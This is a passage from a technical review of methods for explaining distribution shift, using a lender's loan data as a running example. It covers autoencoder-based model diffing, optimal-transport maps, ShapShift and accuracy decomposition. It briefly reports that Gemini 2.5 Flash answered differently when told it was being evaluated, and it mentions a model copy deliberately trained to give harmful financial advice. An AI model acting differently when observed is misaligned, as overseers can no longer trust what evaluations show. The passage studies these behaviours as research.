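Jiang and colleagues mostly compared datasets of chatbot answers. In one set of tests, they gave 1,000 user prompts to ten leading models and looked for traits that distinguished one model's answers from those of the other nine. In another, they used 1,000 prompts to compare LLaVA-Next, a model trained to handle images as well as text, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it was built from. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks with and without a note that it was being evaluated or deployed. With the evaluation note, it was 23 points more likely to start by stating the problem's aim.

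The toolkit was compared with two methods that use only language models. In both, a model lists the differences between answers to the same prompt. One method then summarises these lists, and the other groups similar differences into clusters and describes each cluster. The table shows some of the largest differences the toolkit found beside similar findings from the clustering method. Each number is the gap, in percentage points, between the named model and the closest of the other nine models.

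| Model | Found with the autoencoder | Found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help: 46.3 | Invites further interaction: 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables: 38.1 | Uses tables extensively: 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens by affirming that it will help: 50.9 | Opens in a friendly or reassuring way: 13.1 |

Both methods found the first two habits. The third is the best argument for the autoencoder because the two descriptions probably refer to the same habit, but the more precise one separates Gemini from the other models much better. Jiang and colleagues report that the toolkit's descriptions had larger gaps on average than those of either alternative.

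A precise description can also be wrong. LLaVA-Next sometimes put words such as "nobody" where they made little sense. The paper's main text describes these as nonsensical artefacts, with a gap of 8.6 points, but the full list in the appendix includes an appeal to common knowledge, with a gap of 15.9 points. Both descriptions seem likely to come from the same features. If so, the gap depends heavily on how the language model phrased the description.

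The toolkit also used fewer tokens, taking 3.5 million to compare the ten models while the two alternatives took 25.3 and 27.5 million. Much of this saving comes from coding each answer once and reusing the codes in every comparison. For a comparison of only LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, the toolkit used 0.7 million tokens and the alternatives used 1.7 and 1.3 million. These counts don't translate directly into money, because the toolkit runs many of its tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model and the alternatives use a cheap commercial one. They also leave out training the autoencoder, which would have to be repeated for texts that the existing one handles badly.

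### When a small difference counts

Jiang and colleagues count a difference as valid if the judge model finds a gap of more than 1 percentage point. With 1,000 answers from each model, a gap of 11 answers is enough. Suppose two models both show some habit in 10% of their answers. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.6 points, and a gap of more than 1 point in the predicted direction would appear by chance nearly a quarter of the time. With 2,000 answers from each, it would still appear about one time in seven. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this noise somewhat if the habit depends on the prompt.

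Two of the four valid differences that the toolkit found between LLaVA-Next and Vicuna were only 1.4 and 1.3 points. The 1.3-point difference concerns garbled characters. It is almost certainly real if 13 answers from LLaVA-Next contained them and none from Vicuna did, but it could easily be noise if the counts were 113 and 100. The published tables give only the gap, so a reader can't tell which applies.

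The rule is safer in the tests with ten models because it compares one model with the highest of the other nine. If all ten had the same habit equally often, any given model would come first only one time in ten. But the toolkit also had thousands of features to choose from in those tests, and the judge checked the descriptions on the same answers that had suggested them. Differences of 40 or 50 points are much too large for these problems to explain. For small differences, the lender should set aside some statements before the search and test the descriptions on those. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also recommends following a search over very many features with formal tests that account for how many were searched.

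### Whether a plain language model does as well

In February 2026, a second group reported that a simple method based on language models could match the autoencoder. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, also compared chatbots by their answers. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the differences between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt.
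2. The software converts these differences into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A language model summarises each cluster in one description.
4. The description is assigned to the chatbot that most of the differences in its cluster pointed to.

This resembles the clustering method that Jiang and colleagues had tested, and Neel Nanda is an author of both papers. The main novelty is in how Kempf and colleagues score the results. They object that a gap in rates mixes up how common a behaviour is with how reliably it distinguishes the chatbots. They therefore generate descriptions from 1,000 prompts and measure two things on 500 others. Frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the judge model sees the behaviour more in one answer than in the other. Accuracy, acc, is the share of those cases in which the description names the right chatbot. The gap combines the two:

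gap = f × (2 × acc − 1)

A behaviour has a gap of 10 points if it appears on 10% of prompts and always in the same chatbot, or if it appears on every prompt but identifies the right chatbot only 55% of the time.

The distinction mattered in the first experiment, which compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%). A ranking by gap would place it below many trivial habits of style, although it is the difference a user would most want to know about. The autoencoder method also found the harmful advice, but labelled it oversimplified or overconfident. Only the language-model method detected that the trained copy's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

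In the second experiment, one copy of a Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this. Kempf and colleagues later discovered that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so no comparison of the texts could have revealed it, even one that wasn't limited to a list of attributes.

The third experiment compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language-model method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method's description mentioned pipe and hyphen characters. Across all three experiments, the methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language-model method gave more general descriptions.

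These results contradict the toolkit paper less than the title suggests, because Jiang and colleagues claimed a clear advantage only for comparisons among many models, and Kempf and colleagues tested only pairs. When Jiang and colleagues compared two models, their descriptions covered about as many answers as the alternatives or slightly fewer. Both teams relied on judge models, whose errors can distort the comparison, and Kempf and colleagues point out that their scores can't show which real differences a method missed.

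The lender also has only two datasets, but its statements don't come in matching pairs. A chatbot comparison can hold the prompt constant, while two randomly chosen loan applicants will differ in almost everything they write. This should favour methods that compare frequencies across whole datasets, but GPT-5 outperformed the toolkit in the best available test on unmatched texts. Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others and checked whether each method identified the genre. GPT-5, which received both sets and wrote one sentence, scored 0.90 out of 1. The toolkit scored 0.75, although its task was apparently easier because the scoring used the closest match among its top five features. On texts rewritten in a different tone, the toolkit scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78. Genres are easy to recognise, however, and GPT-5 might do less well with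 a rare or unfamiliar difference.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on concepts the analyst already knows, but are especially useful for finding unknown ones. Once the lender knows that unpaid debts are worth counting, it can use a judge model directly instead of the autoencoder. For a single comparison of a few thousand statements, the lender could reasonably start with a plain language model, and add an autoencoder if it wants to compare many months or look for rare features.

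### Whether the features work on other texts

A feature is more useful if it still separates the same kinds of text in a later batch. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from a task much like comparing human and ChatGPT answers. Its detector is a logistic regression that recognises machine-written text from autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The paper compares this detector with a version of Gemma 2 2B trained directly for the task. The table gives each detector's AUC on texts like the training data and its range over three other test sets.

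| Detector | Similar texts | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856–0.936 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.971 | 0.942–0.962 |
| Autoencoder features with reliable labels only | 0.952 | 0.882–0.938 |
| Counts of grammar and punctuation | 0.819 | 0.775–0.801 |

The autoencoder features were slightly less accurate on the original collection but kept most of their accuracy on other texts, so they captured something more general than patterns specific to one collection. This advantage shrank when the detector used only features whose labels predicted their activity well, so part of what transferred was hard to put into words.

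But a feature that transfers well isn't necessarily meaningful. Some of the strongest features in this detector concerned HTML code and software licences, which depend more on where the texts came from than on who wrote them. In academic peer reviews, where every trained detector was almost perfect, one of the best features was a double colon after a bold heading. It occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. The difference is real, but a small change in formatting could remove it.

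The labels also tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the language model will label the feature "the word Tom", and a check on the same sample will confirm the label. They informally tested some of the labels and found that about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For the lender, a feature labelled "mentions being late" might respond only to late payments. The label would then wrongly suggest that the feature responds when an applicant writes about her late husband.

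### True differences that don't matter

An open search doesn't take into account which differences the user cares about. If the lender changes the wording of its application form, that change could produce the largest differences in the statements and push the unpaid debts far down the list. Stating the user's goal helps. In a blind comparison on 100 real problems, Zhong and colleagues judged 79% of GPT-3's proposals directly relevant when it was given the goal and 52% when it wasn't. With the goal, the share with no relevance fell from 32% to 12%.

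A relevant difference can also come only from the mix of texts in each dataset, as some of the gaps in HC3 might. If 10% of the statements written in a branch and 40% of those written online mention a credit card, a rise in online applications increases the overall rate even if neither group changes. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) let the analyst name such groups in advance. Their software builds on HypotheSAEs, which they call the current state of the art, by subtracting each group's average from both the features and the dataset labels and giving small groups more weight. The credit-card feature in the example would then show no difference.

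They tested this on summaries of US bills, with artificial differences in several topics, only three of which were targets. They scored each answer 1 if it matched a target, 0.5 if related and 0 otherwise. When the target topics were rarest, the adjusted method scored 0.73 and the unadjusted one 0.39. Asking a language model directly scored at most 0.07, even when the model was given each text's group. The model's answers went unchecked, so this isn't a fair test of propose-and-verify methods. The model may also have described the more common topics correctly and received no credit.

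The adjustment fails if a difference runs in opposite directions in different groups. For example, if online applicants mention a partner's income more often than before and branch applicants mention it less, the two changes can cancel out. Xu and colleagues propose another method for such cases, which estimates a separate effect for each group. It raised the score from 0.48 to 0.60 in a test with reversed differences but did not improve it in the test with rare topics. There is little evidence that the results help real researchers. Experts rated the adjusted method's distinctive findings 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and the ordinary method's 2.5, but there were only five findings of each kind.

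Goals and groups have some of the same limits as a fixed list, because the analyst has to decide beforehand what matters. If the lender asks only for "signs that an applicant may not repay", the search might miss a sharp rise in statements written by chatbots, which could make every statement less informative. It would be safer to search without a goal first, then rank the verified differences by relevance and have a loan officer review the lowest-ranked ones.

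## Explaining a shift by a rule that turns one dataset into the other

Prototypes, feature importances and text attributes all describe each dataset separately and leave the reader to compare the descriptions. Kulinski and Inouye instead explain a shift with a map, T, which changes each record x from D into a record T(x) so that the changed records together resemble D′. For example, T might add $6,000 to every income. Comparing averages also amounts to using a map, one that adds the difference between the two averages to every record. A map need not describe a change in any particular person, since the lender's new applicants are different people from the old ones.

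### The cheapest movement

Many maps can turn one dataset into another. Suppose half of the applicants in D earn $20,000 and half earn $40,000, while in D′ half earn $22,000 and half earn $50,000. One map that reproduces D′ exactly raises the low incomes by $2,000 and the high ones by $10,000. Another raises the low incomes by $30,000 and cuts the high ones by $18,000.

Kulinski and Inouye choose between such maps with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another:

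T_OT = the map with the lowest average cost c(x, T(x)), provided that T(D) has the same distribution as D′

Kulinski and Inouye compare maps by the mean squared distance that they move the records. With distances in thousands of dollars, this is (2² + 10²)/2 = 52 for the first map and (30² + 18²)/2 = 612 for the second, so the first is the better explanation. The lowest possible value, here 52, is the squared Wasserstein distance between the datasets, W²(D, D′). Preferring the smallest movement is an assumption about the shift, which Kulinski and Inouye compare to Occam's razor. Which map moves the records least also depends on how the analyst scales the features, as the choice of prototypes does.

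The cheapest map may change every record differently, which would make it as hard to read as the data. Kulinski and Inouye therefore search only a set of simple maps, Ω, and accept an imperfect match:

T_IT = the map in Ω with the lowest value of: average c(x, T(x)) + λ × W²(T(D), D′)

A larger λ puts more weight on matching D′. Recalculating W² for every candidate map would be slow, so the paper's software finds the optimal matching between the records once, then looks for a simple map close to it.

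### Simple maps and how much they explain

A k-sparse map changes at most k features. The software picks the k features whose averages differ most between the datasets. It then adds a constant to each of them or, in a more flexible version, replaces their values in each record with those of the record's match in D′. Picking features by their averages can miss a feature whose spread has changed. Kulinski and Inouye prove that, for the flexible version, the best features are instead those that change most under the optimal matching.

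A k-cluster map divides the records into k groups and gives each group its own constant shift. To find the groups, the software joins each record to its match and runs k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the joined pairs. Each cluster centre has an old half and a new half, and the group's shift is the difference between them.

Kulinski and Inouye measure the fit of a map by the share of the squared distance that it removes:

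PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(D), D′) / W²(D, D′)

In the income example, adding $6,000 to everyone gives incomes of $26,000 and $46,000, each $4,000 from its target. The remaining squared distance is 16, so the map explains 1 − 16/52 = 69% of the shift. A map with two clusters explains all of it but takes two sentences to state. The user can raise k until the fit is good enough or the explanation becomes too long.

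They illustrated this trade-off with 443 benign and 239 malignant tumours, each described by nine features. Adding constants to four features explained about half of the shift, and adding them to all nine explained nearly 80%. The flexible version reached 100% with nine features, but only because it then has no restriction and reproduces the matching.

Later methods also accept a less exact match to the target in order to change few features. The maps in *Monge, Bregman and Occam* (2023) can change different features for different records. In *Displacement-Sparse Neural Optimal Transport*, Chen, Xie and Zhang (2025) found that a stronger preference for few changes often leaves the moved data further from the target, so they adjust the strength of that preference during training.

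### Census records and online comments

Kulinski and Inouye applied a four-cluster map to the Adult census records, again comparing men (D) with women (D′) by age, education and income. The map lowered income most for a cluster of middle-aged men with a bachelor's degree. Nearly 100% of these men had a high income, compared with 38% of the corresponding women. Kulinski and Inouye concluded that the income gap is widest in this group and that a programme against inequality could focus on it.

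The matching could produce a similar fall even if the gap were the same at every age and level of education. Income helps define the clusters, so the software can easily group the high-earning men in one of them. In Babbar and colleagues' sample of the same records, 29% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes. If each man has one match, at most 10/29 of the high-earning men, or about 35%, can be matched with a high-earning woman. The reported 38% is close to that limit. Comparing men and women of the same age and education would better show where the gap is widest.

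For text, Kulinski and Inouye used CivilComments, a collection of online comments, with about 30,000 words as features. They looked for a map from comments about women to comments about men. With three words, the flexible version explained 10.8% of the shift by adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman". Adding a constant for each of the same words explained 2.6%. With ten words, the two versions explained 16.8% and 2.8%.

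The flexible map fits better because it can add "man" to some comments and not to others. But the reader sees only the list of words, not the rule for which comments to change, so the explanation is more complex than its length suggests. It also leaves 83% of the shift unexplained.

The words that the map adds or removes can be hard to interpret. When Kulinski and Inouye compared non-toxic comments with toxic ones, the map removed plurals such as "men" and added singulars such as "woman". They suggested that toxic comments tend to target individuals instead of groups. However, the map also added "people", which is evidence against this interpretation.

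### Paired images

A doctor learns nothing from a map that makes one pixel slightly darker. In *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2022) first tried cluster maps in the latent space of a neural network. They coloured 60,000 handwritten digits so that D′ had redder digits, darker backgrounds or both, and found three clusters that seemed to correspond to these changes. In their 2023 paper, they described the changes in a similar experiment as quite faint, and thought they could probably read the explanation only because they already knew the answer.

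As an alternative, they show the reader pairs of images, each with an original and a version altered to look as if it came from the other dataset. They call the altered images distributional counterfactuals. The reader looks for what changes in every pair and what stays the same.

They tested this on Camelyon17, which has over 400,000 image patches of stained tissue from five hospitals. A network called StarGAN learned to translate patches between the hospitals' styles. A patch and its translations show the same tissue in different hospitals' colours, so a reader can more easily separate the effect of the hospital from that of the tissue than with ordinary samples, which show different pieces of tissue. Translating a patch to the first hospital's style usually made it lighter, while the third hospital's style was a deeper purple. A team preparing a model for a new hospital could therefore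 vary the colours of its training images.

The pairs show only changes that the network can make. On a collection of celebrity portraits, StarGAN turned blond hair brown but failed to remove hair when translating to the "bald" group. Someone who saw only these pairs might conclude that the bald group hardly differed from the others. Kulinski and Inouye also had no systematic way to measure how understandable a set of pairs is.

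### When groups grow or shrink

Babbar and colleagues built a simulated test to show where cluster maps fail. They placed six cluster centres on a circle of radius 10 and drew 60 points around each to make D. For D′, they used centres on a circle of radius 20. When the clusters in D′ also had 60 points each, the map carried almost every point to the right place, and a reader could see how each cluster had moved.

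They then gave the new clusters random shares of the 360 points. With the distribution they used, the largest cluster averages 147 points and the smallest averages 10. Every point in D must still have one match in D′, so some points from clusters that shrank must go to clusters that grew. On average, this affects at least a third of the points. The shift for one cluster therefore mixed several destinations, and the resulting map made no sense. The neighbourhood measures, NSPD and NSDD, separated the changes in cluster size from the changes in position. The shares showed which clusters had grown or shrunk, and the distances showed that all six had moved away from their old centres.

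This test suits prototypes because each cluster moved outward and stayed closest to its own prototype. If evenly spaced clusters had also moved one place around the circle, both methods would have paired them with the wrong neighbours.

Babbar and colleagues also object that the method covers only shifts in averages and needs two datasets of the same size. The first objection does not hold for the flexible k-sparse maps, which can also change a feature's spread. The second holds for the published algorithms, but optimal transport can in general split a record's weight among several matches, and Kulinski and Inouye's own tumour datasets had different sizes.

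Unequal groups cause a more serious problem, which affects the lender directly. Suppose every short credit history is 12 months and every long one is 60. D has 800 long histories and D′ has 400, so the matching that changes the data least turns 400 long histories into short ones. Half the long-history group then loses 48 months and half loses none, so the best single shift for the group is the average, a loss of 24 months. This map explains 50% of the shift, but it gives 800 applicants a history of 36 months, which nobody in either dataset has.

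Kulinski and Inouye anticipated clusters of unequal size, so they cluster the matched pairs instead of each dataset separately. But the matching has already split the groups before the clustering begins. In the lender's case, their printed algorithm with two clusters would leave the long histories unchanged and subtract 32 months from each short one, giving 200 applicants a credit history of −20 months.

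### Letting records appear and disappear

The problem comes from requiring every record to have a match, not from describing a shift as movement. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives a similar example with two distributions, each with two bumps of unequal size. Ordinary transport splits the bumps, while *unbalanced* transport, which lets weight appear or disappear with a penalty, moves each bump as a whole. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) calls this relaxation essential when only part of one dataset should match the other.

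The method in *Scalable Unbalanced Optimal Transport using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) learns a map together with a scaling factor for each record. For the lender, the map could leave every history unchanged, and the factors could multiply the weight of short histories by 3 and of long ones by 0.5. The lender could then reweight its old records by these factors for retraining. In the simulated test, the explanation would be an outward movement and a growth factor for each cluster. Babbar and colleagues tested only ordinary transport, so their result doesn't count against this version.

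One difficulty with unbalanced transport is that the analyst has to choose the penalty for changing the weights. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (2022) describes a parameter that controls how strictly the method preserves the original weights. Suppose the six simulated centres are evenly spaced, and the analyst sets a fixed penalty for deleting one point and creating another. The penalty for moving a point is about 10² = 100 if it goes to its own cluster's new position and about 300 if it goes to the next cluster. A deletion penalty between these values gives the right description. If it is higher, the clusters start to split again, and if it is lower, the software deletes the old clusters and creates new ones without reporting any movement.

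The data alone can't show which penalty is right. If more people with short histories have applied, the lender should prefer the scaling factors. If the misread file caused the shift, 400 long histories really have turned into short ones, and the ordinary map is correct.

### Direction and size

A map's main advantage over prototypes is that it gives the direction and size of the change in each feature. In the earlier prototype example, the NSDD couldn't show whether the short histories of 6 and 18 months had spread out to 2 and 22 or had all fallen to 2. A map within this group distinguishes the two cases. In the first, the 6-month histories lose 4 months and the 18-month histories gain 4. In the second, the 6-month histories still lose 4 months, but the 18-month histories lose 16.

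*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) presents WaX, a method that gives the size of the change but not its direction. WaX divides the Wasserstein distance among the matched pairs of records, then divides each pair's share among the features according to how far apart the two records are in each feature. The features' contributions add up to the whole distance, so a user can rank them without interpreting a transport map.

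One test of WaX used household measurements taken six hours apart, with the true pairs known but withheld from the method. Each method's score measured how well its feature contributions matched the true ones, with 1 being perfect. WaX scored 0.81, the difference in averages 0.54, and two explanations of a dataset classifier 0.26 and 0.34. On electricity data with the same time gap, however, WaX scored 0.88, lower than the 0.94 from giving every feature the same importance. A version of WaX that considers all possible pairs scored 0.98 on that data, but an analyst without the true pairs wouldn't know which version to trust.

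It makes sense for the lender to compare the shares of the main groups first and then fit a map within each group, so that a change in the groups' sizes isn't mistaken for movement. Smaller groups also make the calculation easier, because the computation needed to find the matching grows at least with the square of the number of records. Kulinski and Inouye consider the matching practical only for thousands of records.

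## Whether a difference in the data matters to the model

A map can show the lender that incomes have risen by $6,000, but not whether its model now makes more mistakes. Some researchers think only differences that affect the model are worth explaining. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that engineers watch for changes in the features as a substitute for measuring accuracy, although the two are only weakly related. Losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating a single other column may seriously harm it. An explanation that lists every difference would then make the harmful ones hard to find.

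The argument for comparing the data without a model is that the result has more uses. Even people who have no model can use it. A lender may use the same applications for a fraud model, a pricing model and its budget, and a difference that is harmless to one may matter to another. A conclusion about one model also goes out of date when the lender retrains it. Steinhardt's workshop talk *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations* treats explaining the shift and explaining the model's behaviour as two parts of the same problem.

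Analysts can use the new records to calculate the effect on accuracy only if they make an assumption about what has stayed the same, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

### From the mix of applicants to accuracy

Suppose the lender's model is right about 95% of applicants with a long credit history and 75% of those with a short one. (Approving everyone would be right about 80% of the short histories, but the model errs on the side of caution because a default costs more than a lost customer.) If the relation between inputs and repayment stays the same, the lender can calculate the model's accuracy from the shares alone:

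accuracy in D = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

accuracy in D′ = 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%

The model's overall accuracy falls by 8 points even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged. If it had been 90% accurate on both groups, the same shift would not have lowered its overall accuracy.

With many features, analysts use importance weighting, which gives each labelled record in D a weight equal to the frequency of records like it in D′ divided by their frequency in D. Here, applicants with short histories get a weight of 3 and those with long histories get 0.5. In D, the model was wrong about 40 applicants with long histories and 50 with short ones. The weighted errors total 40 × 0.5 + 50 × 3 = 170 per 1,000, which again gives an accuracy of 83%.

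This estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 new labels. The figure for short histories comes from only 200 old applicants but now counts for 60% of the total, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way. The method also works only if every kind of record in D′ appears in D. If the lender had never lent to anyone with a short history, it would have no errors for that group to reweight.

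### What unlabelled data cannot show

If the relation between inputs and repayment has changed only for short histories, and the model is still 95% accurate on long ones, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 38%, if it is wrong about every short history, to 98%, if it is right about all of them. If the relation has changed for long histories too, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The new records and the model's predictions for them are identical in all these cases, so no calculation on them, including a test for explanation shift, can distinguish these cases.

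Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) formalized this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that the analyst knows the full distribution of inputs and answers in D and of inputs in D′. Even then, the analyst can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on D′ if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y | X) for D′. In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for D′, and no single method can work for every type of shift.

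The lender could have this problem even if it knew the shift was either a covariate shift or a label shift. Suppose credit history is the only input and the share of short histories has risen to 40% instead of 60%. Under covariate shift, 95% of applicants with long histories and 80% of those with short ones still repay, or 89% overall. Under label shift, short histories are as common within each outcome group as they were in D, at 17% of people who repay and 50% of people who default. The overall share can then reach 40% only if 31% of the new applicants repay. A model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 89% of the time under covariate shift and 31% under label shift.

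A loan officer would probably reject the second possibility, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the data. Unlabelled data can still rule out some explanations. The 60% share in the main example can't come from label shift alone, because the share would reach only 50% even if every new applicant defaulted.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own prediction. The lender's model is wrong about 90 of the 1,000 applicants in D, so the analyst sets a confidence threshold that 90 of them fall below. If 170 of the new applicants fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 83%. In tests on images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts.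 For example, if rents rise and more people default, the model's confidence doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 83% however many predictions are wrong.

### Explaining a change in predictions

The lender needs no labels to measure how its model's *predictions* have changed. ShapShift, a method that Bewley and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the structure of decision trees to explain a change in the average prediction.

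A decision tree sends each record through a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The leaves are the same for D and D′, so the average prediction can change only if the share of records with a yes changes at one or more splits. Each share is conditional, because it is computed only over the records that reach that split. ShapShift divides the total change in the average prediction among these shares, using the same Shapley calculation as in the loan-approval example.

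In the paper's toy case, the tree has three splits and four leaves, and the average prediction rises by 0.26. Each split has a share of records for which its feature is true, and the three shares give eight combinations of old and new values. The first split is on feature x₁, and a fall in the share of records where x₁ is true accounts for more than the whole rise. Among records where x₁ is false, x₃ has become more common, which lowers the average slightly. Among records where x₁ is true, the share with x₂ hasn't changed, so its Shapley value is zero.

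Most tree-based models in use are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. The shares in one tree don't fully determine an ensemble's predictions, because the other trees can use other features. The average prediction for the records in a leaf may therefore change. ShapShift treats the changes in all these leaf averages as one extra factor in the Shapley calculation and reports its contribution as unexplained.

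For example, the approval model in the earlier Shapley calculation approved 260 fewer applicants per 1,000 because of changes in credit history and employment. Suppose approvals among long-history applicants also fall from 90% to 85% because of a change in income, which this tree does not use. Of the 280 approvals now lost, the formula attributes 210 to credit history and 40 to employment, leaving 30, or 11%, unexplained. In the ensemble version of the paper's toy case, the average prediction rises by 0.341, and 28.3% of that rise is unexplained.

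For an ensemble of trees, ShapShift repeats the calculation for every tree and keeps the one that leaves the least unexplained. In an ensemble of 100 trees predicting whether breast tumours were malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. For a neural network, ShapShift builds a separate tree to stand in for the model, choosing splits so that the network's average prediction within each leaf is similar for D and D′. On a diabetes dataset, a ten-leaf tree built this way left 8.1% unexplained, compared with 73% for a tree built in the standard way to imitate the network.

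Bewley and colleagues also tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between US states and years, using five census tasks such as predicting income or employment. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% for each of the four types of model. They adapted Kulinski and Inouye's transport maps to the same job and measured how closely each factor's assigned contribution matched the effect of changing that factor alone. The median correlation was 0.998 for ShapShift, 0.875 for cluster maps and 0.755 for sparse maps. The comparison favours ShapShift somewhat, because the maps were designed to describe data rather than explain predictions.

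Bewley and colleagues trained each model on data from both D and D′, whereas the lender's model was trained without data on the new applicants. The unexplained part is also a net figure. If approvals rose by 5 points in one leaf and fell by 5 points in another of similar size, the two changes would nearly cancel, and the explanation would appear almost complete.

ShapShift explains changes in a model's predictions, not in its errors. In the breast-cancer example, the predicted share of malignant tumours fell by 25.3 points, mostly because more samples had a low score for one feature of the cell nucleus. The tumours may have been less dangerous, or the laboratory may have changed its procedure. Bewley and colleagues say that deciding between such explanations takes knowledge of the field. ShapShift also has nothing to explain when there is a pure concept shift, even if the model's accuracy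 has fallen.

ShapShift can divide a change in the average of any single number calculated from the data into parts. If both datasets have labels, that number could be the model's error, but the unexplained part would then include any change in the relation between inputs and labels. Separating that change from the others requires a different method.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy

Once the lender learns who repaid, it can measure the loss of accuracy directly and try to divide it among the causes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues do this with Shapley values and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The lender's graph might have arrows from employment to credit history and from both to repayment. This gives three mechanisms: the distribution of employment, the distribution of credit histories given employment, and the probability of repayment given both. The method estimates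 the accuracy for each combination of old and new mechanisms by reweighting the data, then applies Shapley's formula. The result is detailed, but it depends on the graph, which many lenders would struggle to draw with confidence.

Cai and colleagues need no graph and divide the loss only between the inputs, X, and the relation P(Y | X). The difficulty is that analysts can compare the relation in D and D′ only for records that occur in both. If D′ contains companies and D doesn't, there is no old repayment rate for companies to compare with the new one. They therefore construct a shared distribution, s(x), from the frequencies p(x) in D and q(x) in D′:

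s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

It gives most weight to records that are common in both datasets and therefore hard to assign to either one. To estimate it, the software trains a dataset classifier, then weights each old record by the probability that it came from D′ and each new record by the probability that it came from D.

For the lender, the formula gives a shared population in which 36% of applicants have short histories. Suppose rents have risen, and 15% of short-history applicants now default who would have repaid in the past, as the model predicted. The model's accuracy on short histories falls from 75% to 60%, and its overall accuracy in D′ is 74%. The method moves from the old error rate to the new one in three steps.

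| Share with short histories | Relation to repayment | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (D) | as in D | 9.0% | |
| 36% (shared) | as in D | 12.2% | 3.2 points |
| 36% (shared) | as in D′ | 17.6% | 5.4 points |
| 60% (D′) | as in D′ | 26.0% | 8.4 points |

The change in the mix of applicants accounts for 3.2 + 8.4 = 11.6 points of the loss and the change in repayment for 5.4. Shapley's formula would give 11 and 6. Neither answer is more correct, because the two changes interact. The rise in defaults causes a larger loss when more applicants have short histories. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions in their tests. They also warn against reading much into the split between the two steps that change only the inputs.

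#### Tests on census data

Cai and colleagues created some shifts themselves to check whether the method identified them. For the model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, they deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states and affects employment. The method attributed a substantial part of the loss to P(Y | X). When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

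In this case, the method correctly identified the type of shift but couldn't show which variable was missing. The researchers already knew, but an ordinary analyst would have had to guess from knowledge of the two states, perhaps helped by a model-free comparison of their populations. The type of shift also depends on which columns the data contain. Adding education turns much of what looked like a concept shift into a covariate shift.

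In another test, they trained a model only on people aged up to 25 and applied it to the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to people who were rare or absent in the training data, and the dataset classifier relied most on age. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely too common in the training data, more of the loss came from the step between D and the shared distribution. Reweighting the existing records was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

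#### Making the datasets look alike

The most revealing test trained models on satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. One model, a Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN), learns features that predict the answer but make the two datasets hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary network, DANN lost less accuracy from changes in the features but much more from changes in the relation between the features and the answer. Overall, it did no better on the new images.

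This is strong evidence against judging a model's safety by how similar the datasets look. A dataset classifier using DANN's features would find a smaller difference between the datasets, but the model would be no more accurate.

### How often the relation changes

The lender's 83% estimate is trustworthy only if covariate shift is the main problem. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how often that is the case. It uses Cai and colleagues' method to divide the accuracy losses in WhyShift, its collection of shifts from US census and traffic data. In 87.2% of the 169 dataset pairs reported, all with accuracy drops of more than 8 points, more than half the loss came from concept shift, a change in P(Y | X). The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, attributing the loss "primarily" to such changes in 80% of pairs. The table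 gives the paper's selected examples of natural shifts.

| Task | Shift | Loss of accuracy | Part from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
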